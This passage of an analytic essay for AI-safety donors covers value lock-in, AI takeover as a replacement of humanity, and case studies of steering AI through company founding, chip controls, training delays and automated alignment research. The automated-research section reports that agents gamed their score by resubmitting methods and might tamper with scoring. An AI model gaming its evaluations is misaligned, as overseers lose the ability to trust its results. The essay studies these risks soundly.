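All of this concerns whether choices can be made to last, but premise 2 also requires someone to make them last. Some rulers have wanted to. The pharaoh Akhenaten, for example, tried to end the worship of every Egyptian god but one, though the old religion returned after his death. Elected governments mostly hope to improve things rather than preserve them, but Holden Karnofsky suggests in *Weak point in most important century* that more governments might choose to keep what they have as technology leaves less to improve.

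The chance that lock-in has happened also grows over time. If society has a constant 0.1% chance each year of entering a condition that never ends, it has an even chance of entering it within about 700 years and is almost certain to do so within 10,000. This supports the view that lock-in will happen eventually, but gives no reason to expect it near the arrival of AGI, when people alive today could influence it.

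### MacAskill's case that lasting events may come soon

MacAskill tries to supply that reason in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay for Forethought. He looks for events whose effects are contingent, persistent and predictable in value. The first division of the stars among settlers could be one such event. Its effects are contingent because governments might auction the stars, share them by treaty or let the first arrivals keep them. They are persistent if the owners can defend what they hold, and predictable in value if people can tell now that one method would lead to a better civilisation than another.

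He expects AGI to speed up technology so much that several relevant developments arrive within years or decades of each other.

| Development | How it could make early choices last |
|---|---|
| AGI-run institutions | An AI enforces a constitution, and the original version checks its successors |
| Immortality | Rulers stay alive, and could copy themselves to fill the army and police |
| Designed successors | People choose the values of their children and of the AI systems they create |
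| Self-modification | Believers make themselves unable to doubt their religion or party |
| Technological maturity | No new inventions remain to upset the balance of power |
| Concentrated power | No rival remains to force a change |
| Strong defences | Groups keep whatever territory they first acquire |

Several of these would work without a dictator. MacAskill mentions the idea, associated with Max Planck, that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress happens the same way, well-meaning parents and companies could end it by giving every new person and AI system the prevailing values. Rival countries could also make a treaty permanent by building armies of AI systems that obey it, provided each side could inspect the other's systems.

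Space settlement might come surprisingly early. He estimates that the energy the sun gives off in minutes or hours could send small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. He thinks, without much confidence, that star systems will be easier to defend than to conquer. An attacker would have to travel for years in plain view, using information years out of date, and a cloud of dust could destroy anything approaching at near light speed. He accepts that permanent borders would not by themselves stop anyone's values from changing, because ideas could still cross them.

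Lock-in could also begin before all this technology exists. Suppose a world government is secure for 10 years and uses them to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how fast the danger falls. If h(t) is the risk of losing power at time t, the chance of never losing it is

P = e^(−∫h(t)dt),

which is above zero only if the total risk over all time is finite. As an illustration, suppose the government has a 10% chance of falling in the first stage and that the chance halves at each later stage. It then has about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. But if the chance stays at 10% per stage, it has a 35% chance of surviving for 10,000 years and a 17% chance of surviving for 1.3 million, and it will eventually fall. Growing steadily more secure is therefore not enough. Security has to improve faster than the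 stages lengthen.

### How much this century might settle

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible values spread around their average. If V is the value of the future and I is the course of events up to 2100, then

Var(V) = E[Var(V | I)] + Var(E[V | I]).

The first term on the right is the variance that will remain, on average, in 2100. The second is the variance that events before then will settle, which MacAskill puts at about a third of the total. On that estimate, the best prediction anyone could make in 2100 would have a correlation of about 0.58 with how good the future turns out to be. A third is a lot to settle in one century, but it leaves two-thirds of the variance to be settled later.

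He thinks most of the reduction will come from causes other than extinction or AI takeover, because futures in which people survive and keep control could still differ enormously in value. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, gives an example in which the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80%, but the surviving future is only 10% as good as the best one people could achieve. Removing all risk of catastrophe would gain 2% of the best future's value (20% × 10%), while making every surviving future as good as the best would gain 72% (80% × 90%). He suspects, however, that the larger gain is harder to achieve.

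The estimate of a third is a personal judgement, and it depends heavily on how long the effects of lesser events last. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a later paper on the same subject, imagines a world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioweapons but make civilisation 5% less valuable for the rest of its existence. If the best outcome is worth 1, the future is worth 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it, so creating the government would be the worse choice. But if people overthrew the government after a tenth of civilisation's life, the loss would be only 0.5%. The future would then be worth 0.995 with the government, so creating it would be the better choice.

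A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an online post about that paper, thinks the contrast with existential risk is exaggerated. In the commenter's view, most lock-ins with predictable long-run effects would leave the future with less than a tenth of its potential value, and so would count as existential catastrophes. That would change how people classify the work without making it less important.

### If another civilisation took humanity's place

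People often treat extinction as the one event whose lasting effects are obvious. MacAskill thinks this is too simple, because someone else might fill the gap. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. Taking both figures as 50%, there is a 75% chance that something replaces us. The long-run gain from preventing extinction is then

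V_H − c × V_R,

where V_H is the value of a human future, V_R is the value of the replacement and c is the chance that there is one. With c at 0.75 and equally good civilisations, the gain is only a quarter of V_H, which matches the 75% discount MacAskill gives as an example. If the replacement would be half as good, the gain is 62.5% of V_H. If it would be more than a third better than ours, preventing extinction makes the long-run future worse.

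The discount should be smaller for the most destructive catastrophes. MacAskill notes that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would also threaten the planet's habitability.

After an AI takeover, c would be close to 1, because the AI systems would probably build a civilisation of their own. The gain from preventing takeover is therefore roughly V_H − V_AI, where V_AI is the value of that civilisation. Someone who refuses to say which civilisation would be better, and so counts them as equal, must put this gain at zero. The same person would still give a programme that prevented extinction by pandemic a quarter of its original value.

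On these figures, preventing a takeover does more long-run good than preventing an equally likely extinction only if the AI civilisation would be worth less than three-quarters as much as a human one, which many people will find easy to believe.

### Whether history's constant change would continue

Almost nothing in politics has lasted even a thousand years, which is a natural reason to doubt premise 2. MacAskill answers by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest. The comparison shows only that change can stop, and whether it will stop depends on what has been causing it.

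Finnveden and colleagues discuss four causes of change in societies: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and rebellion. Nazi Germany, which its leaders called the "Thousand-Year Reich", ended after 12 years because it lost a war. Japan almost gave up guns while it was isolated, then took them up again after an American fleet appeared in 1853. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. A world government run by loyal AI systems could in principle remove all four causes.

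Removing just one of the causes that can end a regime would achieve little. Suppose, for illustration, that there are four causes and each has a 1% chance of ending the regime every year. The regime would then last about 25 years on average. Removing one cause would raise this to about 33 years, and removing three would raise it only to 100.

The evidence on leaders' deaths fits this pattern. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the replacement of leaders was by far the largest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, presumably because something else would soon remove them.

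If even one of the old causes persists through the transition at its usual strength, premise 2 fails for governments, laws and values. It would still hold for extinction, because no later war or rebellion could reverse it.

### Hanson's doubts about a single power

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 response to an earlier book by MacAskill, the economist Robin Hanson argues that immortality produces neither stable values nor control of the world. Nations and firms can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not age, but people keep altering it. Hanson thinks a single power could impose its values forever only if one AI system suddenly leapt far ahead of everyone else, and he is sceptical that this will happen.

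MacAskill's later essay argues that power could also become concentrated less suddenly. If AI progress keeps accelerating, even a small lead could become decisive, so he expects one country or alliance to end up far more powerful than the rest. He also describes ways that choices could last without a single winner, such as permanent treaties and strong defences. If Hanson is right, the clearest mechanism supporting premise 2 fails, leaving only these others, which would probably determine less of the long-run future.

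Hanson also doubts that a world government would keep working well. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he points out that each change to a large piece of software tends to make its parts more dependent on one another. Further changes then become harder, until someone discards the whole system and starts again. He sees similar decay in legal codes and empires, and cites a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues that found premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged. Firms are a weaker example, because older ones grow more slowly but their risk of dying does not seem to rise with age.

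Error correction fixes copying mistakes, so it would not prevent this kind of decay, which comes from deliberate changes. The founders' stored mind could remain perfect while the institution around it became too complex to carry out its instructions. Frequent resets or a halt to innovation might help, but Finnveden and colleagues are least confident in that part of the argument.

However, decay might not bring change. Firms discard old software because they can replace it with something better, while a world government with no rivals could keep working badly for a very long time. Decay could therefore end a lock-in early, or it could make a permanent government worse than its founders intended. The second outcome is compatible with premise 2 but makes the value of what lasts harder to predict.

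In his book, MacAskill favoured a long period of reflection before humanity made irreversible choices, with institutions strong enough to limit competition in the meantime. Hanson also warns that such institutions might themselves lock in the values of the day. This objection bears more on premise 4, because it suggests that trying to prevent lock-in could cause it.

### Competition across space

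Societies that fix their values might lose to societies that can still adapt. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that fixed goals may put a society at only a small disadvantage, because AI systems with very different aims could be equally good at building factories and weapons. This argument is weaker for an institution that protects its goals by banning better AI or halting research. It could safely do that only if it had no serious competitors.

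Distance may be less of an obstacle to lasting values than it appears. Settlers too far apart to communicate could each carry an exact copy of the same values and agreed rules for settling disputes if they met. But this works only if one group controls who leaves. If several groups with different values set out early, none will govern all of space, though each may keep the share it claims.

Hanson expects any power based on Earth to face aliens in roughly a billion years, so "forever" is an exaggeration. But a billion years is thousands of times longer than our species has existed, and would easily satisfy premise 2.

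If competition always selected the same winning values, the distant future would be predictable, but nothing people did now would change it. In the notation used earlier, V(A) − V(B) would shrink towards zero. The same would be true if every civilisation that reflected for long enough reached the same moral conclusions. *Beyond Existential Risk* doubts that either force is so strong. Future people might understand the competitive pressures and agree to restrain them, and an immortal dictator could learn what was good and not care, or deliberately avoid finding out.

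### A gap between AGI and lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues do not claim that lasting institutions would be possible as soon as AGI exists, since people might need more time to develop AI with the right kind of stability. During that time, earlier achievements could still disappear.

Take the earlier example of a rule on testing AI models, and suppose its effect disappears at a continuous rate of 5% a year. If AGI arrives in 10 years and lock-in follows at once, the effect has a 61% chance of surviving until then. If lock-in comes 30 years after AGI, the chance is 14%.

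Faster progress would not necessarily help. If AI compressed those 30 years of change into three, the rate of loss might be ten times as high, and the effect's chance of surviving would again be 14%. That chance depends on how much upheaval comes between AGI and lock-in, and AGI may produce a great deal of it in a short time.

The same upheaval would give people in power a reason to seek stability early. If AI systems think and act far faster than people, officials could live through many lifetimes' worth of crises and might want stronger controls just to keep themselves safe. A group that held power when AGI arrived could defend its position throughout the gap, as in MacAskill's example of the world government, but a testing rule would survive only if someone with power kept choosing to defend it.

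A gap of decades would therefore weaken premise 2 most for the modest policies that donors usually fund, less for who holds power, and not at all for extinction. A donor who expects a long gap has more reason to work against extinction or a seizure of power than to campaign for a particular rule.

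## Whether attempts to steer AI have had the effects people expected

Even if choices made around the arrival of AGI would last, a donor still needs premises 3 and 4, that people can change how AI arrives and that they can tell which changes are improvements. People have tried to steer AI for more than a decade, so we can now check whether some of their actions reached their immediate targets, such as keeping chips out of a country or making a model lie less often. We can't yet tell whether any of them improved the long-run future, because the transition they were meant to improve is still under way.

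### Founding companies to make AI safer

Some of the leading AI companies began partly as safety projects. OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, in part so that Google would not control advanced AI alone. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) recounts how Amodei pioneered OpenAI's GPT-3, the language model that led to ChatGPT, then left to co-found Anthropic. Both companies were meant to be more careful than the existing ones, but they also added to the number of competitors.

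In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he expected Anthropic, by building AI carefully, to start a "Race to the Top" in which rivals adopted its safety methods and matched its standards to compete for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He reports that once a few recruits have cited a practice, those companies almost always take more interest in it.

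Rivals have copied some of Anthropic's promises. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, and other leading companies then wrote their own versions. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, and OpenAI soon promised the same.

These promises have been less reliable than they first appeared. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in 2025 that Anthropic had released a model under its third level of safeguards without first defining the fourth in the detail it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy specified which abilities would require the fourth level. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that evaluators are not getting the full access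 that employees have, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

The most serious charge against Anthropic is that it sped up the race it hoped to make safer. Amodei partly concedes this. He thinks a leading company can do more to pull others towards good practice, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi argues that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence induces others to pursue it too, which does more harm than good if even the best safety practices are inadequate. A commentator quoted in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) argues that if a company so worried about AI builds it anyway, everyone else will feel free to do the same.

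David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulations that suited it. Albergotti thinks the fear is sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be aligned, and notes that he was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. But founding Anthropic could have helped or done harm whatever its founders' motives, so these arguments do not settle which it did.

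Anthropic's annualized revenue tripled between March and July 2025, to nearly $4.5 billion. METR estimated in late 2026 that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. These figures don't show how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic, whose researchers would probably have built AI elsewhere.

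As a rough calculation, suppose that each year of alignment research reduces AI risk by one percentage point, a guess from the 2022 paper on timelines. If Anthropic brought superintelligence forward by six months, it added half a percentage point of risk, and it does good overall only if its methods and example reduce risk by more than that. Nobody has measured how much risk Anthropic has added or removed.

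### Limiting China's access to chips

American limits on selling advanced chips to China had a clearer goal. Shortly before they began in October 2022, then national security adviser Jake Sullivan said the United States should seek the largest possible lead in such technologies, rather than try to stay only a couple of generations ahead, as it had before.

Companies on both sides adapted quickly. The American chipmaker Nvidia designed weaker chips that met the limits, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a highly capable model on one of them. The US government tightened its rules in 2023 to cover those chips. In 2025 it blocked sales of another weakened chip, then allowed them again within months. Chinese labs also rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, so they did not have to import them. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres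 that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Smuggling is another way around the limits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing in December that he now believed it was happening, PBS News reported.

After four years of controls, the American lead is modest. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best Chinese model available for download was about three months behind the best public American models. Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Amodei puts the American lead over China at six to 12 months at most, with rare exceptions.

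Chinese labs might have caught up without the controls, so a short lead does not prove that the controls failed. The best sign that they matter is a report in The Business Times about the Chinese lab Moonshot. Unnamed sources said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to chips abroad. If they are right, a shortage of computing power holds Chinese labs back, and the earlier rules still let them use chips abroad, one of the main ways around that shortage.

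Critics also say that the controls helped China's chip industry. In May 2025 Huang, who has an obvious interest in selling more chips, called them a failure that had spurred Chinese competitors, and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. A month later, the official in charge of export controls told Congress that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 that year, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted. Both could be right, since controls can increase demand for Chinese chips long before Chinese factories can meet it. But both statements are too old to show what those factories can make now.

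Amodei thinks a longer American lead is an improvement, because he wants to keep authoritarian states from building the most powerful AI first, and because a lead gives American companies room to slow down. In his September essay he proposed working with China on safety while keeping the controls. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Xi Jinping called this a "Cold War playbook". A Chinese state newspaper described it as an attempt to hold China back with technological barriers. Even so, the White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so the controls have not ruled out all cooperation.

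Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. On that view, controls that lengthened the lead by a few months would do harm if they prevented such an agreement. They might also do good by giving China a reason to negotiate, so a longer lead would not by itself show whether the controls had helped.

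### Slowing down voluntarily

People have proposed pausing AI development since at least 2023. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought researchers could learn enough from the models, and progress was fast enough, that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

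On November 30 he announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

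Amodei considers six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, gave a median estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is delayed.

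The waiting period might matter more. The group estimates from its model that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. The group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A company can't use its newest model to build the next one during the wait, so the delays can add up from one model to the next.

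Even two or three extra days of research might be worthwhile. If each year of research lowers the risk by one percentage point, 2.5 days would lower it by about 0.007 points, which is equivalent to saving roughly 550,000 of the people alive today. This assumes that researchers use those days as well as any others. Some critics of pauses argue that a delay can backfire, because computing power keeps accumulating in the meantime and progress may be more abrupt when it resumes.

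Anthropic said it delayed its next model to improve security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Lifland's estimate leaves out any benefit from this work. The delay could have been worthwhile if it made the next model better aligned or prevented its theft, even if it slowed nothing down.

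Outsiders will struggle to check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to proceed. In October, Anthropic told prospective shareholders about a delay of more than a month, weeks before it presented the delay to the public as a safety measure. It also released several new models that autumn. Its shares rose nearly 16% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

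A slowdown would do much more if several companies joined it. After the September essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. President Trump rejected the idea, telling reporters that whoever wins AI wins. Participants would also have to agree on what to slow. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier of AI, though he preferred "pacing" it to a pause.

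On September 18, less than a week after Amodei's essay, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public statements in favour of slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei's essay had warned that some kinds of coordination would need the government's help. The suit could discourage companies from cooperating on safety even if it fails. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

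In July, before any of this happened, Zvi had argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that companies and governments must prepare for a slowdown before they need one. The lawsuit supports that advice. A company can postpone its own training run in a day, but a joint slowdown needs rules that rivals, courts and governments will all accept.

### Training models out of known failures

The clearest success on this list is a laboratory study. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could make other models safer. They chose ten failures that researchers already knew how to measure, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and inventing facts.

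For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, spend about half an hour training a small open model with it, and receive a score on three to five tests. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards improvement on every test. With two tests, for example, shares of 40% and 10% give a geometric mean of 20%, while shares of 90% and 0% give zero.

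The agents did what the researchers hoped. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a test the agents never saw. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of work.

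That comparison gives the agents an advantage. The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues therefore present the result as evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing what to measure and improving on the methods agents find.

A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the methods reported in the study came from these attempts, but Chen and colleagues warn that agents that optimize harder for high scores might tamper with the scoring itself.

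They then tried something closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, and training on that data brought the early version to 65% on an alignment test. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The test covered the same ten failures, so the result doesn't show that the early version was nearly as safe in other ways.

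The most important failures may be ones that nobody knows how to measure yet. Some may appear only in more capable models, or only after a model has worked independently for days. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would survive long further training on other tasks. They worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because researchers get quicker feedback on what a model can do. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) writes that AI is well suited to "number-go-up" tasks, but that people must still decide which numbers are worth raising.

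AI is also good at the same kind of task when the aim is to make AI more powerful. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight fixed problems in AI research and measured how much computing power their experiments needed to match the best human expert. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the expert, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Automated research could therefore speed up both safety and capabilities, and whether that lowers the risk depends on which gains more. Lifland doubts that superintelligence will be safe to build within a year or two, even with AI's help.

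### Judging safety research in advance

Donors usually have to choose a project before anyone has tested the idea. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) examined how well AI could make such choices. They used a model to write proposals for safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They then built a set of 92 pairs of proposals from the judgements the researchers were most confident in.

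The best model picked the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of 92 pairs. Random guessing would average 50% and would reach 60% about 4% of the time, so this is weak evidence of any skill. In a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree with the set's labels 77% of the time. That is much better than guessing, but they selected the pairs for agreement, so researchers would probably agree less about proposals in general.

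Agreement is also different from being right. Suppose two judges are each right with probability q and make their mistakes independently. They then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²,

which equals 77% when q is about 87%. But if the judges share the same training and fashions, they could agree just as often while being right no more than half the time. Nobody has tested whether the proposals that experts prefer make AI safer, and such a test might take years.

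*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature available in 2025, then compared them with work published in the same fields in 2026. The models predicted the broad directions of that work but did much worse on specific approaches. This comparison too measures agreement with researchers, who may have chosen poor directions or approaches.

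AI also struggles with research when nobody can quickly score the result. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote the papers rejected both attempts. The agents proposed promising directions but dropped them because of poor data, and finished with more than half their budget unspent. Two cases cannot establish a general limit, and the researchers may have preferred their own approaches. But the experiment fits the results of TASTE. At present, AI helps donors much more with improving a measured quantity than with deciding which projects deserve money.

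### What made some results easier to foresee

The four kinds of action differ in how directly they affect their targets, how well outsiders can measure those targets, and how many people have reason to resist them.

| Action | Path to the immediate target | Can outsiders measure it? | Who may work against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models out of known failures | Direct | Yes, with public tests | Few people, though AI agents sometimes cheat |
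| Limiting China's access to chips | Fairly direct | Partly | Chinese labs, smugglers and chip sellers |
| Delaying a training run | Direct for the delay, indirect for slower progress | Hardly | Competitors, investors and some customers |
| Founding a safer company | Long | No | Competitors, and sometimes its own investors |

Results were most predictable when few steps separated the action from its intended effect, the target was measurable and few people had a reason to resist. The chip controls had a measurable target, but their opponents kept finding new ways around them. Founding a company required much more to go right, because the company had to survive, reach the front of the field, keep its standards and persuade others to adopt them. If each step had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of all four would be about 41%. Even then, the benefits would have to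 exceed the harm from faster competition.

These features also help explain why easily foreseen effects may matter less. Researchers can predictably make a small model less deceptive, but doing so does little by itself to determine who holds power after AGI arrives. Export controls and new companies could affect that much more, but their effects are harder to foresee, partly because so many people care about the outcome. DiGiovanni would add that even a reliable improvement to the transition could turn out to be harmful overall because of unknown consequences.

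Cases chosen in hindsight are weak evidence for any such pattern. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of three features, especially when the laboratory research has all of them and the founding of companies has none. Anthropic attracts attention because it succeeded, while companies that failed with the same aims are easy to forget. Researchers are also more likely to publish experiments that work.

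Predictions recorded in advance would be a better test, and a few now exist. One is that the gap between Moonshot's major releases will double if it loses access to chips abroad, which anyone could check if that happens. The estimate that Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days is much harder to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened if training had begun in November.

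## Whether to act now, save, or prepare for a later arrival

A donor who has chosen AI still has to decide when to spend. The $10,000 could pay for research this year, or it could stay invested until someone has a better idea of how to use it. Researchers face a similar choice between problems that matter if AI automates its own development next year and problems that matter only if that takes until the 2040s.

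### The case for patience

The simplest reason to wait is compound interest. A fund that earns 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, as MacAskill pointed out in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020). The world economy grows too, but investment returns usually exceed its growth rate. If the fund's return is one percentage point higher than that rate, its share of the world economy becomes about seven times as large over the same period. Someone who cares about the next billion years loses almost none of that future by waiting two centuries.

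Knowledge also grows. Suppose a donor today has a 60% chance of choosing the right project, and a successor with the same aims will have an 80% chance. Passing the money on then raises its expected value by a third, even if it earns no interest.

In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), the economist Philip Trammell argues that patient donors must also consider how their timing affects what other donors give. If a patient donor pays for something early, impatient donors may contribute less. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), he finds that in the simplest cases, patient funders spend nothing at first and impatient funders spend nothing later.

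Saving carries its own risks. The fund could lose money, or its later managers could stop caring about the founder's aims, which people call value drift. In an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more*, Trammell argued that the likely benefits outweigh such risks. A simple formula combines these considerations. If r is the yearly return, d the yearly chance that the money is gone or misused, and k the good a dollar does after T years compared with today, then waiting multiplies the value of the gift by

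(1 + r)^T × (1 − d)^T × k.

With a 5% yearly return and a 2% yearly chance of losing the money, a dollar saved now will be worth about $4.20 on average after 50 years. Waiting is then better unless a dollar will do less than about a quarter as much good in 50 years as it does now.

For work on existential risk, k is very hard to estimate. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* acknowledges that there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing such risks changes over time.

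### Whether this is the hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought we live at "the hinge of history" and that the next few centuries would be the most dangerous and decisive. If he was right, k could be tiny. To make the idea useful for donors, MacAskill defined a time's influentialness as the expected good that a given amount of direct spending can do at that time. He argued in 2020 that people alive today are probably not among the most influential who will ever live.

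MacAskill's first argument is that anyone alive today is unlikely, by chance, to be among the most influential people ever. If a hundred trillion people are yet to live, a person picked at random has a one in 100 million chance of being among the million most influential. To raise that probability to one in ten, a donor would need evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. A conventionally significant result in a medical trial gives a factor of about 3. The arguments that superintelligence will settle everything are informal, so MacAskill thought it more likely that they contain a mistake than that the claim is true. People also tend to exaggerate the importance of their own time. More than two thousand years ago, Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

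The second argument is that influentialness has been rising. An educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural, would have done better to leave money to us than to spend it on their own priorities. If knowledge and morals keep improving, we should leave our money to our successors for the same reason.

MacAskill also gave reasons to think that people today might be unusually influential. Humanity still lives on one planet, where a single group can influence everyone. Economic growth is unusually fast and cannot last. If it continued at 2% a year for 10,000 years, the economy would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. He concluded that the most influential people may well live in the next few thousand years, but he saw no strong reason to think they are alive now.

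Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, rejects both arguments. The first assumes that humanity will survive and become enormous, whereas people who think this time is pivotal usually think so because humanity might not survive. If N is the number of people to come, in millions, the starting probability should be the average of 1/N over all possible futures. This can be far larger than 1 divided by the average N. For example, if there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the probability is at least

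0.1 × 1/7,700,

or about 1 in 77,000. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence with a factor of about 8,500. That is still very strong evidence, but the requirement is over a thousand times weaker than MacAskill's.

Mogensen objects to the second argument because he thinks MacAskill does not clearly separate spending from investing. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but seems to count lasting changes in a society's values as direct spending. It is also unclear how he would classify a course that trains AI safety researchers. If anything done for the distant future counts as investment, longtermists are investing no matter what they do, and the advice to invest does not help them choose between options.

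MacAskill has since told 80,000 Hours that he has moved closer to Parfit's view. However, a donor doesn't need to know whether this is the most influential time in all of history, only how it compares with later times when the money could still be saved and spent. AI may make that period far shorter than 200 years.

### How a deadline changes the sum

Suppose that money will be useless once transformative AI arrives, and that the chance of this within five years is 1 in 5, as Ord estimates. In five years, $100 invested at 5% a year grows to $128, but there is only an 80% chance of being able to use it, so its expected value is $102. A 2% yearly chance of value drift or other loss reduces that to about $92. If the chance of transformative AI within five years is instead 50%, the expected value, with the same yearly risk of loss, is about $58.

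A deadline can therefore cancel the gain from ordinary investments, but a donor might still wait if projects were likely to improve quickly. Early models did not always recommend rapid spending. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* describes one in which donors should spend nothing on AI safety research while AGI is very unlikely within the decade, and about 3% of their capital a year once the median forecast for its arrival is within a few decades. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* discusses the same model and reports that the best rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if AGI is expected early. The author says the model is wrong but thinks it could still be right in the ways that matter.

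The assumption that money loses its use is also disputable. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, a 2025 online discussion, the researcher Tristan Cook guessed that capital would most likely be useless after AGI, so donors should give more aggressively now. He thought the most likely outcome was that AI would disempower or kill people, and that even good outcomes might leave little role for private wealth. Another participant expected a period when AI was already transforming society but people could still influence the result. Donors would understand the problems better by then, though many more people would also be trying to solve them.

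### Cook and Corlouer's model of spending

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a more detailed model. They imagine a single funder who controls all the philanthropic money for AI safety, which they put at $4 billion, and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. The funder can spend on research, spend on influence over AI development, or save. If M is the amount of money, r its growth rate, and x_R and x_I the yearly spending on research and influence, then

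dM/dt = rM − x_R − x_I.

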